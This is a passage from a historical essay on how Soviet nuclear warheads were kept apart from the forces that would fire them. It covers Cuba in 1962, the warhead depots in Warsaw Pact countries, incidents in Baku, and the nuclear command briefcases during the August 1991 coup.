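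Eisenhower gave the military custody of the remaining weapons at its bases in 1959, and by 1966 the Commission had only about 1,800 left, about 6 per cent of the stockpile. Its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, proposed giving these up too, which would cut 36 jobs and save $293,000 a year. President Johnson agreed in February 1967. According to the Department of Defense's history, officials had finally accepted that it made no sense for civilians to have custody of warheads on missiles in silos and submarines, because the time for decisions had shrunk from hours to minutes.

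Both countries put warheads on silo missiles in the 1960s and left them with the crews, although their politics had little in common. This suggests the missiles themselves were a large part of the reason. The comparison also weakens the argument that a government that keeps bombs from its soldiers must fear a coup. The United States did so for two decades because it believed in civilian control, without seriously expecting its generals to seize power.

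Technical and political reasons are also hard to separate in the American record. The removable nuclear component made bombs awkward to assemble, but it also gave civilians a small part they could keep from the military. Storing Soviet bombs in parts may have reassured the leadership in the same way, whatever the engineers' reasons for doing so.

### Weighing the motives

The two countries differed over everything except the strategic missiles and the navy. By 1967 the United States had aircraft on alert with nuclear bombs loaded. The Soviet Union could have done the same, but for more than twenty years it chose not to. The need to assemble weapons explains why separate custody began and, together with unready missiles, why warheads were not kept on the missiles in silos until the later 1960s. It cannot explain the decision not to load the aircraft.

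Fear of accidents and unauthorised use explains the separation better. It fits the unarmed bombers, the sub-units that held anti-aircraft warheads, the order of work in the silos and the design of the command system. It does not fit the submarines or the years when silo crews probably had armed missiles without good locks. In both cases separation would have removed much of the state's ability to retaliate, and the leadership accepted the risk. Separating army and air force warheads weakened that ability less, because planners expected a crisis long enough to bring the warheads forward.

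The coup explanation fits the list of weapons that stayed apart almost as well, since a rebel general would want bombs, shells and short-range missiles. But it fits the arrangements for controlling them badly. In 1958 the leadership gave the depots to the Ministry of Defence, a strange choice if it feared the military might turn the weapons on the Kremlin. Two of the three people who probably had to join the call about the preliminary command, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, came from that ministry. The rule that a first strike needed an order from the defence minister as well as the supreme commander also gave the military a check on the political leader.

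Party leaders had other ways to watch the high command, including the KGB's special departments, so they may have feared their generals without relying on warhead custody to restrain them. The motives also overlapped at lower ranks, since a depot officer who refused to issue a bomb without an order from the General Staff would have stopped both a reckless colonel and a disloyal one. Soviet planners may never have thought it necessary to say which one they had in mind.

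## How did custody work in Cuba and the Warsaw Pact countries?

In Cuba in 1962, Soviet specialists kept the nuclear warheads in depots separate from the missiles. But the specialists and the missile crews served under the same general, and at the height of the crisis he moved some of the warheads up to the missiles. In Eastern Europe, from the 1960s, allied armies had aircraft and missiles that could carry nuclear weapons and trained to use them, but only Soviet troops held the warheads.

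### Who had the warheads in Cuba

In June 1962 the Soviet leadership approved Operation Anadyr, a plan to station nuclear missiles and a large Soviet force in Cuba. The 12th Main Directorate supplied the warheads. Its chief, General Bolyatko, gave his orders directly to Colonel Nikolai Beloborodov, whose unit prepared the warheads. Beloborodov sailed with the first shipment in September aboard the *Indigirka*. The Northern Fleet had hidden explosives in the hull so that the ship could be sunk to prevent its capture. Beloborodov writes that he and the captain were to decide together whether to sink it, and that he carried the key to the demolition device throughout the voyage.

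The lines of command were less clear on land. Beloborodov reported on the warheads in writing to the defence minister, Marshal Rodion Malinovsky, and orally to General Issa Pliyev, who commanded all Soviet forces on the island. Pliyev told him to settle practical questions with a deputy. Ten officers from the centre inspected the warheads and helped maintain them, but the warheads went to technical bases attached to the forces that would fire them.

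The base at Bejucal, near Havana, held the warheads for the medium-range missiles and belonged to the division that had the missiles. An officer named Romanov commanded it. In the division's report after the operation (51st Missile Division, 1962), its commander, General Igor Statsenko, counts four technical bases among his units. He writes that Romanov will be punished over a fatal road accident, and that the division tried to remove another base's commander, who had started drinking heavily. So the careers of the officers who held the warheads depended on the general whose regiments would use them.

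Secrecy also removed the check of written orders. In the Soviet Union, a custodian could insist on one before issuing a warhead. In Cuba, Beloborodov and Pliyev's staff agreed to put nothing in writing and to stay off the communication lines, so all instructions were oral. Statsenko approved of the same practice in his division, which received more than 800 papers a month at home but ten during the tensest period in Cuba.

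### What was on the island

The American journalist Michael Dobbs traced the warheads through American reconnaissance film and interviews with Soviet veterans, and the National Security Archive (2008) published the results. The account below draws on his findings and Beloborodov's memoir.

| Weapon | Warheads | Yield of each | Where the warheads were |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-12 medium-range missile | 36 | 1 megaton | Bejucal; some near Sagua la Grande from 27 October |
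| R-14 intermediate-range missile | 24 | 1 megaton | Aboard the *Aleksandrovsk* |
| FKR cruise missile | 80 | 14 kilotons | Around Santiago de Cuba and probably near Mariel |
| Luna short-range rocket | 12 | 2 kilotons | Managua, near Bejucal |
| Bomb for the Il-28 aircraft | 6 | 12 kilotons | A seaside property once used by the dictator Batista |

A 2018 book notice from the National Security Archive puts the total at 162 warheads and describes them all as stored in Cuba and made ready to fire. That figure seems to include four nuclear torpedoes on submarines, and the 24 warheads for the R-14 missiles never left their ship. That leaves 134 ashore, 98 of them for short-range weapons that could have hit an invasion force or the American naval base at Guantanamo.

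Some of these short-range weapons were in the original plan, which had sixteen cruise missile launchers with five nuclear warheads each, according to Soviet planning papers that the National Security Archive (2013) published in translation. In September Khrushchev added the Luna rockets and the bombs but turned down eighteen longer-range army missiles.

The Cuban depots were poorly suited to storing warheads, which deteriorate when they get too warm. Storage temperatures never fell below 25°C until Beloborodov's men brought them below 20°C with household air conditioners and ice from the food trade. Documents that the Russian defence ministry declassified in 2022 contain similar complaints about the climate, and the Wilson Center's *Blundering on the Brink* describes troops who arrived unprepared for it. Security was also light. CIA analysts photographed Bejucal repeatedly but dismissed it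 because it had only one fence. This made the warheads safer from American bombs, but the fence would not have been much of an obstacle to anyone on the island who knew what was inside.

### How far the warheads were from the missiles

The depot at Bejucal was 110 kilometres from one missile regiment, 150 from another and 480 from the third, which Colonel Sidorov commanded. The two nearer regiments needed 14 to 16 hours to prepare their first salvo, and Sidorov's needed 24.

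By Statsenko's account, these distances resulted from unfinished construction rather than a safety measure. The Soviets were building a warhead bunker at every missile site, and the warheads had to stay at the central depot until the bunkers were ready. If the work had finished on time, each regiment would have had its warheads next to its launchers, held by a technical base from its own division.

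On the night of 26–27 October, Sidorov's regiment collected warheads from the depot and moved them to its launch area. The regiment's preparation time fell from 24 hours to 10. Dobbs dates Pliyev's decision to the afternoon of the 26th and the warheads' arrival to about noon on the 27th.

Older accounts deny that this happened. *The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations* (Kramer, 1995) relied on an interview in which Beloborodov insisted that no warhead of any kind had left storage during the crisis, and that none could have left without his knowledge. Another Soviet general backed him. Statsenko's report, written within weeks of the events, is better evidence than an interview given 32 years later. Beloborodov also contradicts the interview in his memoir, where he writes that the custodians took "partial measures" to bring warheads closer to remote units.

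It is less certain that Pliyev defied Moscow. Kramer writes that on 26 October Pliyev apparently told Moscow he had decided to move warheads closer to the missiles and asked for approval, which Moscow refused. Pliyev's message has not been found. The reply Kramer cites, Malinovsky's telegram of 27 October, forbids the use of nuclear weapons but does not mention moving them. If the time on it is Moscow time, Malinovsky sent it while Sidorov's warheads were still on the road. Pliyev may have acted before he had an answer, and then received one that didn't tell him to turn the convoy round.

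### Moscow's orders

On 22 October 1962, the day President Kennedy announced the blockade, Malinovsky ordered Pliyev to prepare to repel an American landing together with the Cuban army (*Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV*, 1962). Pavlov was Pliyev's code name. Pliyev could use all his forces "excluding the weapons of Statsenko's and of all Beloborodov's cargo". Statsenko's weapons were the medium-range missiles, and Beloborodov's cargo was every warhead on the island. Malinovsky gave this restriction to Pliyev and not through the 12th Main Directorate, which suggests he thought Pliyev was able to use the warheads.

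The order of 22 October left nuclear weapons out of the defence plan. The explicit ban came on 27 October, when Malinovsky "categorically" confirmed that Pliyev must not use nuclear weapons from missiles, cruise missiles, Luna rockets or aircraft without orders from Moscow. Kramer quotes the word "categorically" in describing cables of 22 and 25 October, but the telegram of the 22nd does not contain it.

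Writers still disagree about what Pliyev was allowed to do before then. General Gribkov, one of the operation's planners, told a conference in Havana in 1992 that commanders had authority to use the short-range weapons if the Americans landed. He presented an order dated 8 September that gave Pliyev this authority if he lost contact with Moscow, but Malinovsky had never signed it. Gribkov and other veterans then said that Malinovsky had given the authority orally before the commanders left. Kramer concludes that Pliyev had no such authority at the time of the crisis.

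The National Security Archive leans towards Gribkov's account, reasoning that Moscow probably would not have sent the ban of 27 October unless it feared that commanders thought they could fire. But that telegram refers to a numbered message and looks like a reply to Pliyev's request of the day before, which would be reason enough to send it. Oral authority is possible, but the telegrams are weak evidence for it. After 27 October the rule was clear, whatever commanders had heard in Moscow that summer.

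### What stood in Pliyev's way

If Pliyev had ignored the ban, he would have needed at least ten hours to prepare the medium-range missiles, as well as the help of Statsenko, the technical bases and the launch crews. Beloborodov told a Russian newspaper in 1992 that the missile officers also needed orders from the General Staff through their own chain of command, and that the custodians needed separate codes before they could issue a warhead.

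The National Security Archive also believes that the commanders could not physically fire these missiles without codes from Moscow, but Kramer writes that no nuclear weapon in Cuba had a technical safeguard. Soviet weapons had no blocking devices in 1962, so both could be right if the codes were used to check whether an order was genuine. Such a code would not have stopped an officer from firing without one.

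The short-range weapons were easier to use, and no one has suggested that they needed codes from Moscow. *One Minute to Midnight* (Dobbs 2008) reports that a convoy of nuclear cruise missiles moved to a launch position 15 miles from Guantanamo on the night of 26–27 October. Around the same time, Beloborodov's men were unloading cruise missile warheads from the *Aleksandrovsk* and sending them to the units.

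Beloborodov's memoir gives little reason to expect that the custodians would have refused to cooperate. He describes an evening on the coast near Mariel when he and other officers watched American warships, discussed what they would do if war came, and decided to fight beside the Cubans. He judged that with odds of ten to one against them in conventional arms, only tactical nuclear weapons could repel a massive assault. He thought using them would be lawful in principle, and also "the beginning of the end". Custodians restrain a commander best when they do not share his danger, and these men would have faced the same invasion as their commander.

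On 27 October air defence troops in Cuba shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance aircraft, although their rules allowed them to fire only at attacking planes. Khrushchev mistakenly thought Castro had ordered it. The unit had everything it needed and the missile was already on its launcher, so there was no convoy or ten-hour preparation during which anyone could have asked Moscow.

### Taking the warheads back

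After Khrushchev agreed on 28 October to withdraw the missiles, the short-range warheads stayed. In early November Malinovsky told Pliyev that they should remain in Cuba "under your command". Anastas Mikoyan, whom Khrushchev had sent to calm the Cubans, then proposed handing the remaining Soviet weapons to the Cuban army once its soldiers had learned to use them. Moscow agreed on 9 November. A few days later Mikoyan told Castro that inspectors would find it practically impossible to locate the warheads, which suggests that the offer included them.

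Mikoyan changed his mind within two weeks. Castro had ordered his gunners to fire on low-flying American aircraft, and had told the Cuban representative at the United Nations that "we possess tactical nuclear weapons". On 22 November Mikoyan told Castro that an unpublished Soviet law forbade the transfer of nuclear weapons to other countries. He had probably made up the law. Castro pleaded to keep the weapons and offered to hide them in caves.

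Beloborodov's men began to collect the short-range warheads on 25 November, and the warheads left Cuba on the *Arkhangelsk* on 1 December. The R-12 warheads had probably left a month earlier on the *Aleksandrovsk*. In some accounts, the short-range warheads left on 20 November, but that is the date of a telegram in which Malinovsky ordered them home on the *Atkarsk*.

### Warheads on allied soil

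The Soviet Union had begun equipping its allies for nuclear war before it sent anything to Cuba. From the late 1950s the Czechoslovak, East German and Polish armies received aircraft and missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, and the Bulgarian, Hungarian and Romanian forces followed. Moscow called these allied forces the Warsaw Pact's "joint nuclear forces". Their crews practised nuclear strikes in exercises from early 1962, though the Soviet High Command alone decided when the simulated use of nuclear weapons would begin.

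Kramer reconstructed the agreements behind this arrangement from East German, Czechoslovak, Polish and Hungarian archives. Each was a secret treaty between Moscow and one ally.

| Country | Date | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| East Germany | Early 1960s | Some 16 storage sites, run by troops of the Soviet forces in Germany |
| Czechoslovakia | August 1961 and February 1962 | Moscow may send warheads in an emergency |
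| Hungary | Shortly before December 1965 | Storage of Soviet warheads |
| Czechoslovakia | December 1965 | Permanent storage at three sites in the west of the country |
| Poland | Early 1967 | Storage of Soviet warheads |

Most officials in the host countries never learned of these agreements. János Kádár, the Hungarian party leader, signed for his country and kept the document from nearly everyone else. General Karel Pezl, chief of the Czechoslovak General Staff in 1991, said that no Czechoslovaks were allowed into the depots, and that the guards turned away even Soviet officials who had no direct part in running them.

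Some of the warheads were for Soviet units in these countries and some were for the local armies. An allied missile unit would have passed to direct Soviet command before it received a warhead. A Polish or Czechoslovak government had no chance to refuse consent, as a NATO ally did under the two-channel system known as dual key. Once its soldiers were under a Soviet general, it could only have told them to disobey.

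### The allies ask for a say

In January 1965 the Pact's leaders met to discuss a NATO plan that might have given West Germany access to nuclear missiles. The Romanians and Czechoslovaks argued that Moscow should respond by giving its allies a direct say in the use of nuclear weapons on their soil. They were worried because Soviet theorists had begun to write about a nuclear war confined to Europe, which would have been fought largely on the allies' territory. Brezhnev refused, and the communiqué proposed a nuclear-free zone in central Europe instead.

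Romania tried again in East Berlin in February 1966. That May the Czechoslovak defence minister, Bohumír Lomský, who had signed the depot treaty five months earlier, publicly called for the allies to have more responsibility in the Pact. Kramer also writes that a detailed Romanian proposal for a share in nuclear decisions leaked to the French communist newspaper *L'Humanité*, although the headline of the article he cites is about the Romanian foreign ministry denying having asked for anything. In July Romania, Czechoslovakia and Hungary asked for greater rights of "co-determination". Moscow responded in September with a large exercise in which only Soviet commanders authorised the simulated strikes.

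Kramer thinks that Cuba made Moscow so unwilling to share control of nuclear weapons with its Warsaw Pact allies. Khrushchev had at first considered giving Castro command of the short-range nuclear forces on the island, so he might have accepted a dual-key system in Europe. Then on 26 October 1962 Castro urged him to launch a nuclear strike on the United States if the Americans invaded, and Pliyev asked for looser rules. Kramer also argues that under a dual-key system, an East German government might have hesitated to approve strikes on West Germany while the battle moved on, and an ally's preparations in a crisis might have convinced NATO that an attack was coming.

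Kramer calls his conclusions tentative because the most important documents were in Moscow and closed to him. The timing counts against part of his argument. Moscow signed its agreements with East Germany and its first two with Czechoslovakia before the crisis, and these already gave the allies no control over the warheads. Castro's message did not settle the matter on its own either, since two weeks later Moscow agreed to let the Cubans have the remaining weapons. The November talks, which Kramer does not discuss, support him better. Mikoyan withdrew the offer because he had spent three weeks watching an ally who would not follow instructions.

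Moscow had reason to be just as cautious about Romania, although the Soviet leaders apparently did not know it. Raymond Garthoff, a retired American ambassador, revealed in the same issue as Kramer that in October 1963 the Romanian foreign minister had privately promised the United States that Romania would stay neutral in any war caused by something like the Cuban deployment. The Romanians later told the Americans that there were no nuclear weapons in their country and offered to let them check. The Romanian army had launchers by then or got them soon after. Because the Soviets kept the warheads elsewhere, Romania would have had no nuclear weapons if it had pulled out of a war.

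The split between states did not restrain the Soviet generals. The troops at the East German depots belonged to the Group of Soviet Forces in Germany, so its commander, like Pliyev, controlled both the custodians and many of the launchers. Kramer dates the first electronic locks on Soviet tactical weapons to the early or middle 1970s. Until then that commander, with thousands of nuclear weapons on allied territory, was restrained much as Pliyev had been, by his own orders and by the custodians' willingness to wait for theirs.

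## Did separate custody stop irregular orders and seizures?

Separate custody stopped irregular orders and seizures only some of the time. In 1975 the head of a warhead base refused to hand over four warheads because the order was not in writing. A year later an army commander ordered six warheads out without the authority to do so, and the attempt failed because of flat tyres. In January 1990 nationalists reportedly attacked nuclear sites near Baku, and the military fought them off and flew warheads out. The leaders of the August 1991 coup included officials whose orders the custodians were supposed to follow, and by one anonymous account the custodians obeyed them. After the Soviet Union broke up, some custodians in Ukraine swore loyalty to the new state.

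### One order in the wrong form, one from the wrong person

At the end of 1975 General Viktor Kulikov, the Chief of the General Staff, visited the 24th Missile Division of the Strategic Rocket Forces. At a regiment's command post he gave a spoken order for the missile technical base to deliver four nuclear warheads. The head of the base refused. He came to the command post and asked to speak to Kulikov alone because the subject was top secret. Kulikov then dropped the order and admitted that the base chief was right. Saichuk tells this story without naming a document or witness. He says Kulikov gave the order because he knew little about how warheads were issued, not as a test.

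If the story is true, a fairly junior officer turned down the most senior soldier in the General Staff. But he objected only to the form of the order. The rule required a written order from the Chief of the General Staff, and Kulikov, who held that post, could have written one. The incident doesn't show what the base chief would have done with a signed order that he thought was mad.

Saichuk says such misunderstandings were quite common because secrecy kept even high commanders from knowing how the custodians worked. In his other example, from 1970, General Obaturov, who commanded the Carpathian Military District, ordered new anti-aircraft missiles into a warhead store because it was secret and had free space. Marshal Zakharov, then Chief of the General Staff, cancelled the order from Moscow, so stopping it did not depend on the custodians.

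The 1976 inspection in Belarus is more troubling, because no rule let an army commander issue warheads, even in writing. As part of a combat alert, General Armenopolov ordered the army's mobile technical base to deliver six warheads within four hours. He had just seen that many of its vehicles had flat tyres or no batteries, and he wanted to show how bad things were. Saichuk quotes Armenopolov's own account, which is fairly proud, so it is good evidence of what he did but weaker evidence of how others reacted.

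In that account nobody at the base asks for a written order. The base belonged to Armenopolov's army, which could dismiss the base's commander and soon did, so the base's officers had more to fear from Armenopolov than the base chief of 1975 had from a visitor. An alert also looks like a drill, which gives officers a reason to obey first and ask later. The only recorded objection came from the special department, which could do no more than report the matter, and Armenopolov kept it from sending the report. Since the vehicles never got out in time, we can't know whether the custodians would have handed live warheads to the brigade.

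### Baku, January 1990

*Warheads and Soviet Chaos* (Kramer, 1991) distinguishes the Western fear that plotters in Moscow might launch missiles from the fear that ethnic turmoil might let outsiders seize warheads in an outlying republic. Such a seizure may nearly have happened in Azerbaijan.

Nikolai Sokov, a specialist in Russian nuclear policy, has collected the reports. They concern members of the Popular Front, a nationalist movement whose formal leaders did not control all its followers. At a rally in the second half of January, one radical reportedly promised the crowd he would take control of Soviet nuclear weapons.

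The Russian journalist Mikhail Khodarenok wrote in 2004 that nationalists attacked an air defence unit near Baku that looked after warheads. They captured its commander and exchanged fire with its soldiers, but failed to take the site. He wrote that the unit held out only because it had been ordered to dig trenches beforehand. Nobody has confirmed his account.

In a second report, at least three Tu-22M3 bombers had come to a military airfield to carry nuclear weapons to Russia. As they prepared to leave, a crowd of mostly women, children and old men got through the fence and stood on the runway. The crews then heard that trucks or buses full of armed men were on their way. The group's commander had a bomber's cannon fired into the concrete, starting near the aircraft and moving towards the crowd. The fire cut a trench half a metre deep, the people scattered, and the bombers took off. Sokov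 heard this in the summer of 1991 from a man who said he had taken part, and that autumn someone from a different agency confirmed the outline. Both spoke anonymously. If true, the story would also be an exception to Podvig's belief that Soviet bombers took off with live weapons only for nuclear tests.

The third report, by the journalists Leslie and Andrew Cockburn, describes attackers fighting for 24 hours over nuclear torpedoes at a naval base. Sokov doubts that the Caspian flotilla had such torpedoes, since it faced no serious enemy fleet, and thinks this may be another version of the incident Khodarenok described.

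The airfield story is the best supported of the three, because two people told it within two years of the event. In all three, the warheads' safety depended on soldiers with trenches and guns, and on moving the weapons out. Split custody would have helped only after a seizure, by leaving the attackers with nothing to fire the warheads from. A Defence Ministry spokesman, Lieutenant Colonel Lyaschenko, admitted that stolen warheads would still be dangerous, because the thieves could use them for blackmail.

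Lyaschenko told the Los Angeles Times in *Bush, Soviet Official Offer Reassurances on A-Arms* (1991) that elite units now protected the depots for short-range weapons, with assault helicopters and paratroopers ready to seal off any place under attack. The defence minister, Marshal Dmitry Yazov, had authorised the soldiers to open fire. Attacks on military installations had become common in the Caucasus before dropping off sharply.

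The military also moved the weapons. According to Sokov, the events in Baku set off a withdrawal from nearly all the republics that lasted through 1990 and probably into early 1991. Blair told Congress much the same in July 1991, and doubted that any warheads remained in the Baltic republics. The National Security Archive (2021) nonetheless mentions short-range weapons in 14 of the 15 republics in the autumn of 1991, though it may be describing the earlier distribution.

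Most of the withdrawn warheads went to the central depots of the 12th Main Directorate, which were better guarded than the services' own bases. The withdrawal was hasty, and planners often chose whichever depot was closest or had room. As a result, some depots held more warheads than the rules allowed, and their staff had trouble controlling temperature and humidity. The overcrowding lasted about fifteen years. Because of the withdrawal, the directorate probably held a larger share of the arsenal in August 1991 than at any time since the 1960s. Yazov, who had tightened the directorate's security, was about to join a coup.

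### The three briefcases

On 18 August 1991 a group of senior officials isolated President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday residence at Foros, in Crimea, two days before he was due to sign a treaty giving the republics more autonomy. The group called itself the Emergency Committee and declared the vice-president, Gennady Yanaev, acting president. Its members also included Yazov, the KGB chairman Vladimir Kryuchkov, and the prime minister.

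Gorbachev had one of three portable terminals, known as *Chegets*, for authorising the use of nuclear weapons. The defence minister and the Chief of the General Staff had the others. A *Cheget* is a communications set in a briefcase and cannot launch a weapon by itself. The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button?*, written in 1992, distinguishes "authorizing" controls, such as the briefcase, from the "enabling" codes that let crews launch. The military held the enabling codes.

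Tsypkin translates the testimony that prosecutors took from the officers who looked after Gorbachev's briefcase. Nine General Staff officers had come with him, and three were on duty at a time in a guesthouse about a hundred metres from his house. They obeyed only the president, but KGB guards decided who came in and out. At 16:32 every line went dead except a radio telephone to the local exchange. A few minutes later General Valentin Varennikov, the commander of the Ground Forces and one of the plotters, told the senior duty officer that this was as it should be, that it would last 24 hours, and that the president knew.

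The relief officers were staying in a nearby town without telephone, radio or television. When they arrived the next morning, they hadn't heard the news, and a border guard colonel turned them away and lent them a transistor radio so that they could listen to it. In Moscow, Colonel Viktor Boldyrev, who commanded the unit responsible for the president's terminal, was told that a rockslide had cut the cable. He had already heard about the Emergency Committee on the radio and doubted the explanation. That morning his superior ordered him to have the briefcase brought back. The KGB restored just enough telephone service for him to pass on the order, and the officers wiped the terminal's memory and flew with it to Moscow that evening in the president's aircraft.

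Sokov says that Gorbachev regained control about 73 hours after losing it, when he was back in Moscow. These details conflict, because 73 hours after 16:32 on the 18th is about 17:30 on the 21st, and The Moscow Times reports that he returned in the early hours of the 22nd. If he had no working terminal until then, he was without control for more than 80 hours.

### Could the plotters have launched?

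Sokov argues that once the system registered the president as unreachable, the other two briefcases gained full powers. Yazov or the Chief of the General Staff, General Mikhail Moiseyev, could then have raised the alert level and, if the early-warning system had reported an attack, ordered a launch. Sokov does not know whether they could have launched without such a report. Blair also thought that for three days Yazov and Moiseyev held the power to launch, and noted that the General Staff physically held the codes.

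There is a gap in Sokov's case. By his own description, the other briefcases could order a launch only if the president was out of contact and somebody had already given the preliminary command, and Gorbachev had given none. Sokov answers that Yazov or Moiseyev must have used a briefcase, because nuclear forces went on higher alert on the morning of 19 August. A simpler explanation is that Yazov ordered the alert through the defence ministry. General Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, who commanded the air force during the coup and became defence minister after it, testified to the Russian parliament in February 1992 that Yazov called the ministry's leaders together at six that morning, told them to raise combat readiness, and sent out a signed directive the same day (*Russian Supreme Soviet Investigation of the 1991 Coup*, 1996). Yazov did not need a briefcase to do this, and *The Structure and Operations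 of Strategic Nuclear Forces* acknowledges that the General Staff could order some of the steps that raise readiness.

Several people claimed that the system had been switched off. Tsypkin, relying on the command-system veteran Valery Yarynich, writes that operators in Moscow deactivated the two remaining briefcases after Gorbachev's disappeared, and that Yanaev never gained access to the network. Moiseyev told an Italian newspaper that he had changed the codes himself and made all three briefcases useless. He had a strong motive to say this after the coup failed. If his account is true, one general was able to stop everyone else from using the briefcases.

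Even the evidence from Boldyrev conflicts. In Tsypkin's translation of his testimony, he says that without the president's terminal the whole command system for strategic forces "is disabled". The Moscow Times, drawing on the same prosecutors' investigation, describes him as unworried because losing the president did not affect the country's ability to strike. Valentin Stepankov, the prosecutor, concluded that the army and KGB generals had real control. The first two accounts are easier to reconcile if Boldyrev meant the normal launch procedure and the newspaper meant retaliation, which the head of the Soviet military-industrial commission said the General Staff could order without the president.

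The commanders whose forces would have launched the weapons were another obstacle to the plotters. According to Tsypkin's sources, the heads of the Rocket Forces, the navy and the air force agreed among themselves to block any orders the plotters sent to the strategic forces. Spring (1991), in *Who Controls the Soviet Nuclear Arsenal?*, adds that General Maksimov of the Rocket Forces recalled his mobile missiles to their bases to show Washington that the arsenal was under control. Spring worked for the Heritage Foundation, which was arguing for missile defences, and took the story from an aviation magazine.

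The commanders' opposition was real but cautious. Shaposhnikov told parliament that he had told Yazov the army was doing something wrong, and he later claimed he had been planning an air assault on the Kremlin. *The Russian Military's Role in Politics* (1995) describes him and the commander of the paratroops making private deals with Russian president Boris Yeltsin, who was leading the resistance from the Russian parliament building. But it also quotes a general who recalled that no one refused a task at the meeting where officers received them. Most of the commanders seem to have been waiting to see who would win.

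A deliberate first strike by the plotters therefore looks very unlikely. Nothing suggests they wanted one, and too many people would have had to help. But they didn't need launch authority to have weapons taken out of storage.

### Bombs near Khabarovsk

Sokov cites Igor Kudrin, who commanded a strategic submarine and said in 2011 that all the Northern Fleet's missile submarines went on alert on 19 August 1991, ready to fire even from the pier.

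In the other account, a man who said he had been a navigator on a Su-24M strike aircraft near Khabarovsk, in the Far East, described his regiment going on high alert at seven in the morning, Moscow time. Custodial troops loaded nuclear weapons on the aircraft, for the first time he could remember, and the crews had orders to be ready to take off within an hour. They received two envelopes, one with the codes for arming the weapons and one with their targets. A team from the storage site was to do the first step of arming before take-off, and the crew would do the last step in the air. After an hour, the regiment dropped to four hours' readiness.

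The source is an anonymous blog entry posted in September 2011, twenty years after the event, and no second witness has come forward. The timing is plausible, since seven o'clock is an hour after Yazov's meeting, and an outsider would be unlikely to invent the division of the arming steps between custodians and aircrew. But the account fits poorly with Shaposhnikov's testimony that outside Moscow and the Baltic region the alert was only partly carried out, and mostly meant guarding military camps. In the account, the men who loaded the weapons came from the 12th Main Directorate, but air force technical bases ran most airfield bunkers at the time, so the navigator or Sokov may have named the wrong unit.

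If the account is true, weapons were loaded onto air force aircraft even though the air force's commander, Shaposhnikov, was one of the coup's firmest opponents. Sokov concludes that the order came from above Shaposhnikov and that he could not stop it. The custodians at the base would have received an order from the General Staff through the usual channel, presumably with the right codes. Yazov was still defence minister, Moiseyev was the official whose order was required in peacetime, and the president was, according to the radio, too ill to work. Even the base chief who refused Kulikov in 1975 would have had no reason to object to such an order.

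Separate custody was weakest when a lawful chief joined a coup. Custodians were trained to check whether an order was genuine, and his orders would still be genuine. They could have refused only by deciding for themselves that the ministry's leaders had lost the right to command them, and a state that encouraged custodians to make such judgements would have other problems.

Ordinary officers could be deployed without the written orders that the custodians required. Alexander Lebed, who commanded paratroopers in these years, recalled in an interview quoted by The Moscow Times (2011) that from 1988 his orders to deploy against civilians came only by telephone, never in writing. The custodians' insistence on written orders would have stopped such commands, but Yazov does not seem to have relied on unwritten orders on 19 August.

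### How many people had to collude?

Sokov finds it alarming that three people were enough to take control of the Soviet nuclear forces. The KGB chairman could isolate the president, because the KGB supplied the president's bodyguards and telephones, and the defence minister and the Chief of the General Staff could then run the forces.

The table shows what three people could do at each step. It combines Sokov's reading with the account of a first strike in *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*.

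| Step | Who had to decide on it | Who had to go along |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate the president | KGB chairman | Guards and telephone staff |
| Raise the forces' readiness | Defence minister | Duty officers and local commanders |
| Load bombs on aircraft | Chief of the General Staff | Custodians and air regiments |
| Launch after a warning of attack | Defence minister or Chief of the General Staff, with the president cut off | Command-post officers |
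| Launch first | Defence minister and whoever was acting as supreme commander | Command-post officers willing to create a false attack signal by hand |

The right-hand column involves many more people than the middle one. At Foros, the plot needed Varennikov, two KGB generals, the guards and the staff of the local exchange, and in Moscow it needed a deputy chairman of the KGB and Boldyrev's superior. None of them refused, and several may not have known what they were helping with. Boldyrev's staff were told of a rockslide, and the relief crew were told that their passes were no longer valid.

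People refused more readily when they could see what an order was for. The commanders who dealt secretly with Yeltsin promised to disobey if Yazov ordered an assault on the parliament building, where unarmed crowds stood in the way. Yazov called off the assault on the night of 20 August after a report on the size of the crowds. People ordered to put a regiment on alert could see no victims. A state's protection therefore depends both on how many officials share a decision and on how much each of them can tell about the purpose of the order, and warhead custodians could tell very little.

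The number of independent checks also depends on who appoints the people being counted. Yazov was the defence minister, Moiseyev was his subordinate, and the 12th Main Directorate belonged to the same ministry. According to Shaposhnikov, the heads of the ministry's main directorates attended Yazov's six o'clock meeting, so the head of the 12th was probably there. Requiring both his consent and Moiseyev's to release warheads would have provided little more protection than requiring only one.

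### Guards and telephones

After the coup failed, Senator Sam Nunn asked Gorbachev in Moscow on 2 September whether he had kept control of nuclear weapons during those three days. According to the National Security Archive's summary of the conversation, Gorbachev said "Absolutely" and promised "additional measures", but Nunn was not reassured.

The main measures concerned the KGB. In September 1991 a separate service, answering directly to the president, took over protecting the country's leaders. On 24 December Yeltsin created another new agency, FAPSI, to run government communications. After these changes, no single official controlled both the president's guards and his telephones.

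That lasted until 2003. Tsypkin describes how Vladimir Putin, who had worked for the KGB and headed its main successor, the FSB, gave the FSB some of what Yeltsin had split off, including FAPSI's electronic eavesdropping. The leaders' communications went to the bodyguards' service, which kept them away from the FSB, and Tsypkin thought Putin's lines would not be easy to cut. But one agency now controlled both the president's guards and his telephones, as the KGB had under Kryuchkov in 1991.

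Shaposhnikov told parliament that he had ended the use of spoken orders to move troops. He said troop movements now needed the signatures of both the commander-in-chief and the chief of the General Staff, as well as the approval of the president and the legislature. He wanted it to be clear who had issued each order. The signature rule was close to the one that custodians had enforced on Kulikov, but it required a second signature. It would not have stopped Yazov and Moiseyev if both had been willing to sign.

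As far as is known, nobody changed the nuclear command system. Some years later the Russian analyst Alexei Arbatov proposed moving one briefcase from the Chief of the General Staff to the prime minister, so that a civilian would be next in line after the president, but the government ignored the idea. Sokov thinks part of the problem can't be fixed, because a country that wants to be able to retaliate after losing its leader has to let somebody else act without him, and a plotter can pretend the leader is lost.

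### Whose custodians? December 1991 to May 1992

When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, thousands of its warheads were in newly independent countries. A CIA list from that September, which the National Security Archive published in *3429 Soviet Nuclear Warheads Outside Russia at End of USSR in 1991* (2016), showed 3,429 strategic warheads in republics other than Russia. CIA analysts considered their protection generally adequate unless there was a crisis on the scale of a nationwide civil war. On 15 December Dick Cheney, the US defence secretary, said on television that even if Moscow kept control of 99 per cent of its weapons, 250 could go missing.

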